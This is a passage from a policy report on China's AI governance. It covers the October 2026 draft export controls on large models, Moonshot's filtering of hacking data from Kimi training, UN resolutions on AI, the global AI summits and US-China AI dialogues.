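By then officials were already considering limits. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access, and that the restrictions might cover open-weight models. In a draft published on 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to start registering transfers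 of the listed technologies at once.

The proposed bans include AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ministries would also ban exports of high-performance AI agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems. Other technologies would need a licence, among them tools that help find software vulnerabilities. So would the weights and private technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

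- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognized measure, such as overall performance or number of uses.

ChinaTalk found that as of 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, while four, including Kimi K3, had exceeded the second. Chinese laboratories reach the limit on parameters sooner because they lack computing power and often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each question. Companies can also easily avoid this limit by building slightly smaller models.

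What matters most for inclusion is how the ministry would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment | Developer's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or connection to the developer's servers | No export licence | High: the developer can monitor users and cut them off |
| Light version on a user's device | No export licence | Low |
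| Copy on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible | High |
| Copy on other machines abroad | Licence | Low |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence, almost immediately | None |

A company would need a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but could publish the same model worldwide under an automatic licence. This difference makes sense as a deliberate exception for open source, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson described it as support for an open-source ecosystem. It would be a strange choice if officials mainly wanted to prevent misuse or keep Chinese know-how at home. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the new organization in Shanghai.

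The ministry would exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. The rule, which officials defend as a guard against "uncontrolled" and "improper" spread, could therefore speed up the spread of these models for a few months.

The motives behind the draft are mixed. Banning exports of malware tools is a recognizable safety measure, but a limit on parameters does more to protect commercial secrets. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi treated protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may see no need to separate the two motives. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS had already said in July that she couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology, and the draft doesn't make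 this clear.

Open release continued during the consultation. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). But Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* observed that Beijing was making clear it could stop the releases. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reported that Indian companies that build on Chinese models now face uncertainty about future releases. They can keep the versions they have downloaded. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar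 PV Technologies*.

After the consultation closed, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft with the familiar claim that controls and openness are "by no means mutually exclusive". That is true of a catalogue of many technologies, because a government can ban malware tools and still let companies publish translation software. The claim is much less helpful for a single model that translates, writes programs and breaks into computers.

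### Filtering the training data

Moonshot tried to separate these abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released about a week after the draft rule appeared. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that Moonshot's engineers removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks that the model learned from by trial and error, while keeping general programming. Companies usually add safeguards to a finished model, but filtering the training material is meant to keep the dangerous skill from developing, which leaves less for a user to unlock.

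Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the precautions. On its test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of hacking skill without reversing it.

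General programming skill probably explains most of the remaining ability, because a model that can find and fix a bug can already do much of an attacker's work. Removing that skill would make the model useless to the programmers Moonshot wants as customers. A determined attacker could also collect hacking material and train the downloaded model on it, although this takes expertise and computing power that many criminals lack.

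The filter probably affects ordinary users little, because Moonshot kept the general coding skills that most of them want and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It affects people who defend computer systems more. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But a model that is worse at hacking is also worse at finding security flaws, and a public hospital with old software and no security team has few alternatives.

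Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," The Indian Express reported. That frontier includes models most people can't use, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has reserved for selected organizations. Moonshot could therefore meet that aim by releasing a model slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, and still give everyone an ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

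### Testing and staged release

Testing before release, which Schaefer expects China to expand, restricts access the least if the model passes. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August 2026. Smaller laboratories would find thorough testing expensive, and users would wait longer for new models. The main safety problem is that if testers miss a danger, the developer can correct a hosted model later but can't correct copies on other people's machines. Testers also have to examine what the model can do after a hostile user has retrained it, since the original model's refusals are weak evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.

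A company can also release a model in stages. It might first give it to people who protect important systems, then offer it to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only after others have had time to prepare. The delay helps only if defenders use it to repair weaknesses. Poorer countries would probably wait longest, because companies tend to choose large, well-known organizations for early access. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. That keeps the model under Alibaba's control and leaves foreign users dependent on the company, the kind of dependence that Chinese scholars criticize when the supplier is American.

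China could let companies freely publish models well below the frontier and hold back the few that would help an attacker most. A farm adviser or a rural clinic can often work with one of the weaker models, and its government can afford to run it. Governments that want to build their own advanced AI would still object to the restriction.

Officials would then need a way to tell the models apart, but the tests in the October draft measure size, computing power and rank more than danger. A huge model that is good at translation could need a licence, while a smaller one with strong hacking skills might need none unless officials decided it fell under the separate entries on malicious code or vulnerability tools. In early November the planning ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. If those standards set a level of dangerous ability above which a company must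 not publish a model's weights, officials will have a rule for the case the party formula does not settle.

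## How has China used these ideas at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, China has mostly promoted its state-centred idea of inclusiveness. Safety has played a smaller part in its diplomacy on civilian AI. On military AI, China's positions are often closer to those of other military powers than to those of the developing countries it claims to speak for.

### Why China prefers the UN

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and more than two-thirds of them belong to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that often negotiates alongside China. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, where rich countries wrote many of the early AI principles. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, has called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports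 Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

Chinese scholars contrast this with institutions where countries that contribute more money get more votes. *全球治理倡议中的全球南方* (2026) ("The Global South in the Global Governance Initiative"), a report by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Fudan's AI governance centre and others, uses the International Monetary Fund as its example. The United States holds 16.49% of the votes there, and some major decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. China has a similar power in the UN Security Council, where it can veto any binding decision.

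Governments also do most of the negotiating at the UN. In the organizations that manage the internet, companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Basu (2026) says in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing had to accept this arrangement against its wishes. Such groups can take part in UN meetings too, but only states make the decisions. Xu Peixi, a scholar of internet governance, reports in the 2026 journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan that non-governmental participants in UN meetings on autonomous weapons rose from 28 to 53 between 2014 and 2016.

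Xu is unusually frank that UN talks about development can turn into disputes about American power. At a UN summit on the information society, held in 2003 and 2005, a discussion of the digital divide became a dispute over American control of internet addresses. He thinks the same happened in the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, where states that were officially working to close the divide were in practice looking for ways to deal with American digital monopolies.

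### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States moved first, submitting the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) with 54 other countries on 11 March 2024. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later as Resolution 78/265, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China.

China's answer was the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or Resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists 28 original sponsors, none of them Western. The United States, Britain, Japan and many others joined later, bringing the total to more than 140. India, Mexico and the Philippines did not sponsor it but let it pass. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone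 and Zambia were original sponsors of both resolutions, so they evidently didn't think they had to choose between two camps.

Neither resolution is binding. They differ mainly in emphasis:

| Subject | US-led 78/265 | China-led 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| AI divide | States resolve to bridge it "between and within countries" | Same words, plus cooperation on capacity building |
| Trustworthy AI | Among other qualities, it is explainable, inclusive, "privacy preserving" and "responsible" | Much the same list without those last two; adds "artificial intelligence for good for all" |
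| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
| Safety measures | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, labels on AI content, human review of automated decisions | Action against bias, but none of these measures |
| Open source | Research into its role in closing the divide | Benefits of open models and data, "as well as the potential risks" |
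| Role of the UN | It "uniquely contributes" to consensus on safe AI | It should have a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution, in more explicit words |

The Chinese draft came after the American one, so the borrowing that can be traced is from the American text. China's drafters took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", the request for training data in many languages, and the wording on developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in AI governance.

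The American text already included much of what China argued for, such as funding for poorer countries and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The UN has long used this language, so the overlap is weak evidence that American diplomats copied China. Both governments also needed the support of the same developing countries.

The resolution that China led also gives more attention to individuals than China's own 2023 Initiative does. One paragraph reflects the Western idea of inclusion, asking governments and others to remove barriers for women and girls, disabled people, Indigenous Peoples and the poor, much as the OECD does.

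China had co-sponsored the American resolution, which contains the safety measures missing from China's own resolution, so their absence does not show that China rejected them. Fu described the two texts as complementary and called the American one "more general". But China chose access to AI as the subject of its own resolution.

### A borrowed phrase and a missing principle

Chinese officials often ask for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and China's Resolution 78/311 has a separate paragraph on it. The phrase comes from the American resolution, where the same paragraph also asks companies to follow UN principles on business and human rights. The Chinese resolution leaves out that second request.

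China used the phrase on the day of the vote, when Fu criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had supported the sentence that China was quoting, but the sentence was not binding, and the Treasury completed its rule in October.

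The Chinese resolution also expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI. It names no country, but China regularly describes unilateral sanctions in these terms.

Basu writes that Resolution 78/311 connects AI with national sovereignty. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, told the Global Times that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, a claim from China's 2023 Initiative. But the words "sovereignty" and "sovereign equality" do not occur in the resolution. Its preamble refers to "equal opportunities" for member states "while respecting intellectual property rights". Equal opportunities are weaker than an equal right, and the condition about intellectual property protects the companies that own the technology. Readers who know the resolution only from such commentary would think China had won agreement to a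 principle that the Assembly did not adopt.

### The Group of Friends

To follow up on the resolution, China formed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with Zambia. Any government can set up an informal group like this to promote a subject at the UN. According to Basu, this one consists of 80 countries and UN bodies.

In *China upholds fair, inclusive AI development of world*, the People's Daily columnist He (2025) dates the group's first meeting to December 2023, which is probably a mistake for December 2024. Basu credits the group with submitting the resolution, but the UN record lists only individual countries as sponsors.

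The group's work consists mostly of meetings and seminars. On 6 May 2025 it held an event in New York on moving "from divide to synergy", attended by representatives of the UN's telecommunications agency and more than 70 countries, including Russia, France, Brazil and Ethiopia. The group gives China a regular audience and helps small delegations follow a technical subject. Attendance is weak evidence of support for Chinese ideas, since French diplomats came too. Basu finds that developing countries join such seminars and use Chinese products without endorsing China's wider programme, and that many also value human rights safeguards.

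On 5 July 2026, centres from several countries launched another network alongside the group, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. The Fudan centre is a founding member and represents China in the network, according to Chen.

### From a "central" to an "important" role

While the Assembly was adopting the two resolutions, governments were also negotiating the Global Digital Compact. China and the Group of 77 wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, while the United States and American companies were generally unwilling to give it a part through the Compact. Xu follows one adjective through the drafts of 2024:

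1. On 1 April, states would recognize the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance.
2. On 15 May the role was "vital".
3. On 26 June it was "critical".
4. In the third draft, which states were due to approve in July, it was "important", and it stayed so in the final text.

Xu interprets "important" as a compromise that leans toward the Global South, because the UN kept a recognized role. The drafts show only that the claim grew weaker at each step.

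The negotiators used a "silence procedure", under which a draft passes if no state objects within 72 hours. Australia and others objected first, over data flows and AI governance. The Group of 77 and China then objected to the revised draft because they found its human rights language too broad. The negotiators deleted some of that language, and the Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus in September. The final text lacks the adjective that China and its partners wanted.

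The Compact also led to two new bodies, which the Assembly set up in 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. China supports both, although neither can make rules.

The panel's first report, which its members wrote in three months, found that the AI divide now depends less on who has the technology than on who can shape its future. This finding was useful to Chinese scholars, who had been making a similar argument. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University draws attention to it in an essay published by the university's CISS.

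One member, Song Haitao, heads the Shanghai AI research institute. Presenting the panel's work in Geneva, he said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate technology, audit its safety and set standards. He recommended open-source AI and praised China's capacity building through the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The gaps he described are real, and the panel's members serve as independent experts, but his praise for Beijing is the kind of statement a Chinese diplomat would make.

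### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, led its delegation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (2026). China chose a minister who deals with AI at home rather than a diplomat.

In a session on AI divides, Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, asked all parties to start from "universal benefit and inclusiveness", keep the UN as the "main channel" and concentrate on capacity building. He defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

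Jia's definition of sovereignty is narrower and more commercial than the one in China's earlier texts, where sovereignty mainly meant respect for a country's laws and political system. It suits a time when American officials are urging other governments to adopt the whole "American AI stack", from chips upward. A government that wants to buy from both China and the United States has good reason to like it. The definition does not cover whether citizens may choose a model that their own government dislikes.

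The other speakers had different priorities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for wider access, but wanted any agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes, most of which target women and girls. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that governments, companies and scholars stressed adaptable rules, the digital divide, technological cooperation and human rights, and wanted practical steps to replace abstract ethics. Xinhua doesn't mention the United States or name any delegation that accepted or disputed China's proposals, so its reports are evidence of common themes but not of agreement with China.

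In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. In January 2026, according to the Shanghai Institutes' report, Trump directed the government to withdraw from 31 UN entities. The next month the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Basu adds that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats diplomacy at international bodies as a way to counter Chinese influence there. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments had sponsored each other's resolutions. Two years later China was voting with most of the world, including America's allies, partly because the United States had changed its position.

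China soon took its definition of sovereignty to another UN forum, a new mechanism on the security of information technology that met in New York from 20 to 24 July. China submitted a position paper that reasserts the right to choose AI products and opposes technological monopolies, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). China also proposed a global system for testing how much large AI models endanger cybersecurity. This proposal is more specific on safety than anything in Resolution 78/311, and it would need agreement on who runs the tests and whether companies must submit their models.

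### Military AI on a separate track

Xu's article concerns two tracks of UN debate. One, which includes the resolutions and the Compact, covers only civilian AI. The other covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of more than 120 states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

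In 2018 China proposed to define autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they are fully autonomous, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by themselves. In a July 2022 paper it suggested that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would have at least these five features, and regulate "acceptable" ones.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover very few weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would be acceptable. Armies have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, so this ban would barely restrict China's forces. It would still set a limit, and the 2022 paper would also require permitted weapons to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and to comply with the laws of war.

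American diplomats argued in 2018 that those laws were sufficient and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. China doubted that the laws fitted. It said that nobody knew whether such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, that the weapon would struggle to judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be hard to say who was responsible afterwards. These doubts could support a strict new treaty, but China also warned against prejudging a technology with many economic uses.

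Many developing countries wanted to go further than China on weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, called in 2018 for a binding treaty. A coalition of campaigners had counted 22 states in favour of a ban by November 2017. Nine of them, including Algeria, Egypt and Pakistan, were later among the 28 original sponsors of China's resolution on capacity-building in civilian AI.

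China also prefers different forums for civilian AI and autonomous weapons. For civilian AI, it wants the body with the most members. For autonomous weapons, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, argued in 2024 that the most appropriate place was the convention, where a few states can block a decision. China abstained on a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Xu credits that resolution with widening the discussion. But Fu Cong said in July 2024 that China broadly supported plans for an Assembly resolution on military AI in general.

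Xu attributes the difference to power. States that lead in AI fear that early legal limits would weaken their forces, while weaker states fear that waiting will make the weapons impossible to control. He says strong rules depend mainly on the political will of the major military powers, in which he includes China, the United States and Russia. He is less even-handed about motives, calling China's position "balanced and open" and accusing the United States of seeking hegemony.

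Chinese diplomats use similar language on both tracks, asking for human control and for "common" and "universal" security. In the weapons talks, however, they also want negotiators to consider military necessity and strategic balance. Equality between countries there means that no rival should gain an advantage over China, which does little for a state with no advanced weapons.

### The white paper of June 2026

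On 17 June 2026, three weeks before the Geneva meeting, the State Council's information office published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. It covers the whole international system and carries the authority of China's cabinet. The paper is part of the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in September 2025 with five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. China now places AI within this initiative, whose first principle, sovereign equality, is missing from the 2024 AI resolution.

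Asked about AI at the press conference, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, spoke of multilateralism, openness and inclusiveness and invited other countries to the July conference in Shanghai, China Daily (2026) reported. CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from the Fudan centre, linked the event to plans for the new organization.

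Support for the wider programme is hard to measure. The Shanghai Institutes' report says in one place that more than 100 countries and international organizations back the Global Governance Initiative, and in another that more than 150 do. In December 2025, 43 states formed a Group of Friends of Global Governance, and that number is a better guide to how many governments were willing to commit publicly.

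### What China obtained in agreed texts

China's largest success is that the General Assembly now treats unequal access to AI as a problem for governments to solve together. The Assembly would probably have moved in this direction anyway, since the American resolution began with the same promise to bridge the divide. China made capacity building a separate subject, with the support of more than 140 sponsors, and obtained recognition of the benefits of open models, which Chinese companies publish. It also supported the panel and the Dialogue, where developing countries can speak about AI without an invitation from the G7.

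China did not obtain a central role for the UN in AI governance, the equal rights in its 2023 Initiative, or money. Resolution 78/311 only encourages countries to increase financing and assistance, "including by drawing on voluntary cooperative initiatives". Technology transfer depends on "mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology may refuse to share it. The Assembly addressed its requests to developed countries and to "developing countries in a position to do so", a description that fits China, so Beijing could not present the resolution as a set of requests to the West alone.

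## What has China argued at AI summits and in talks with the United States?

China endorsed the main declaration at three of the four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026, but did not join the agreements at the other, in Seoul. In talks with the United States, Chinese officials have mostly complained about export controls and asked for equal treatment, while American officials have mostly raised misuse of AI. The two agendas moved closer in 2026, when both governments began to discuss what to do if an AI system causes an international incident.

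### The four summits

Britain started the AI summit series in November 2023. None of the summits' joint texts is binding, so signing one had few consequences for a government, and refusing was mainly a political signal.

| Summit | Main subject of the joint texts | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
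| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety institutes, thresholds for severe risk | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China's invitation to the Bletchley Park summit was controversial in Britain. Former prime minister Liz Truss criticized her successor, Rishi Sunak, for it. He replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, according to Henshall (2023) in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The Bletchley Declaration reflects Western worries about frontier AI more closely than any other summit text China has signed. Its signatories warned that the most capable models could cause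 "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They also supported helping developing countries build AI capacity, which is part of China's idea of inclusiveness.

Wu's speech was less accommodating. He said all nations have the right to develop and use AI, repeating a claim from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published two weeks earlier. He also defended the open release of models. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to American chip controls, which the United States had tightened on 17 October.

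Drexel doubted that cooperation would follow. He thought joining the discussion might give China time to develop its own AI, and said American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change. But he said Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China, so the United States was not keeping the issues separate either. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 even though they were on bad terms.

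The Seoul summit produced three government texts, and China endorsed none of them. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI and a statement on linking their AI safety institutes. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement that included plans to define the level at which a frontier model's risk becomes severe.

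In *Can't leave China out of AI*, two Chinese scholars, Li and Li (2024), denied that China was indifferent to safety. They said it wanted to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms", and cited the World AI Conference that China held in Shanghai six weeks later. But they ended by insisting that others must not exclude China, so their article leaves open how much of the absence was China's own choice.

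Their explanation fits the leaders' texts, which came from a small circle of American partners. It fits the ministers' statement less well, because Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it. Fear of risk thresholds is not a convincing reason either, because the Chinese company Zhipu joined the developers' pledge at the same summit, and that pledge also asks for thresholds. Beijing more likely objected to endorsing a process whose terms others had already set. China also had no counterpart to the foreign safety institutes until its association appeared in Paris nine months later.

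In Paris, China sent a more senior envoy, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who represented Xi. The priorities in the signatories' summit statement included widening access to AI and narrowing digital divides, which is close to what China says at the UN. Britain said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, attacked European-style regulation. According to Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, this shocked some Chinese visitors, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed about AI safety.

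Many Chinese participants noticed that the emphasis had moved from safety to development. Some expected the debate on existential risk to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that the danger was near. Others speculated that China and the EU might now work together, though most doubted it because of the two sides' political differences. Geopolitechs also reports that Chinese delegates resented the Biden administration's network of safety institutes, which they saw as a way to set testing standards without China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond with a separate system and that AI governance would fragment, as internet governance had. For these experts, inclusiveness meant a place for China as well as for poorer countries.

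China endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later but left little impression at the summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists the leaders of seven countries, the UN secretary-general and the White House science adviser among those present, but no Chinese official. One participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", as the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of diplomatic effort, though the text suited Beijing. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists democratizing AI resources, social empowerment, and secure and trusted systems among the declaration's headings.

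The United States also endorsed the declaration, so this time signing did not set China apart. Fortune (2026) reports that many participants hoped the summit would keep the benefits of AI from going mostly to a few American and Chinese companies. They saw China as one of the powers that others had to balance, which conflicts with its description of itself as a member of the Global South.

### Why China signed some texts and not others

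The wording of the declarations explains quite well why China signed in Paris and New Delhi, but not its decisions at other summits. China signed at Bletchley Park, where the subject was AI's dangers, but did not join the leaders' declaration at Seoul, which had "inclusive" in its title. The host matters less than one might expect, since China signed declarations at summits hosted by Britain and France, which are American allies, and by India, its regional rival.

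Relations with Washington may have influenced China's decisions about signing. The Bletchley summit took place two weeks before Biden and Xi met in California, when both governments wanted to calm relations. The Seoul summit came a week after Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including electric cars and chips. But China signed in Paris even though Trump had imposed new tariffs on it a few days earlier. Signing there was easier because the United States refused, which let China appear more cooperative by comparison.

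The best single explanation for China's record at the summits is who helped set the terms. Britain invited China to the first summit, and the French and Indian texts were open to a very wide group. In Seoul, a group without China produced the leaders' declaration and the plan for safety institutes. This pattern fits the Chinese idea that inclusion means giving states a voice, but it also fits an ordinary interest in not strengthening a rival's institutions. Four summits are too few to tell the two motives apart.

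### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At their meeting in California, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced the tariffs. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side, and officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side.

The Americans said they had raised concerns at the meeting about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and asked for the UN to be the main channel of governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another round.

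The United States also wanted China to change how its own agencies used AI, and China wanted the United States to relax its chip controls, but neither wanted to do what the other asked. Washington wanted talks partly to learn about China's AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Beijing a reason to be cautious about sending its best technical experts.

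In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding is narrow, and outsiders cannot check compliance. It also would not stop a general from making that decision because of a false alarm from an AI system that watches for missiles. But it was the first point about military AI on which the two presidents had publicly agreed. Little further cooperation followed until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

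### The dialogue of 2026

At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on a "protocol", chiefly to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" such as criminals. The danger was topical because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear of hackers. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke more broadly of AI that serves "the progress of human civilization". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed a more pragmatic approach to AI.

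Chinese opinion about American motives was less friendly by July. According to Asia Times (2026), the United States wanted the September summit in Washington to cover frontier risks and intellectual property protection. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was seeking talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, especially after China signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai. They expected more controls on Chinese AI even if talks went ahead. The controls did come in November, although that doesn't prove American interest in safety was insincere.

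The first session took place in September in New York, just before Xi's visit to the White House. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the teams, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the session was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had conducted the Geneva talks. He Lifeng and Bessent have much more authority, but they also negotiate over tariffs and trade, so AI safety may become something to bargain with.

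On the night of 25 September, after Xi and Trump had finished their meetings, the two governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue by the end of November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement, quoted in The Straits Times, refers to the "China-US AI Dialogue".

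Before the next summit, held at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models. He also wanted a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

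A day later in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The new understanding would cover much more than the one on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence for it because the public account comes from American officials.

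The two governments planned the second official round for 27 November, again within the trade negotiations, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

### How the two agendas differ

By autumn 2026 the two sides had partly switched positions. In Geneva, the Americans had wanted to talk about risk and the Chinese about restrictions. At the White House in September, Xi asked for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also took up the American concern, saying the countries would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

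American officials kept a practical list of risks even while Trump spoke against regulation. Bessent's list covered misuse by criminals, tests before release and alerts about incidents. He did not expect these talks to slow the competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He therefore treats American superiority as a safety measure, which no Chinese negotiator could accept.

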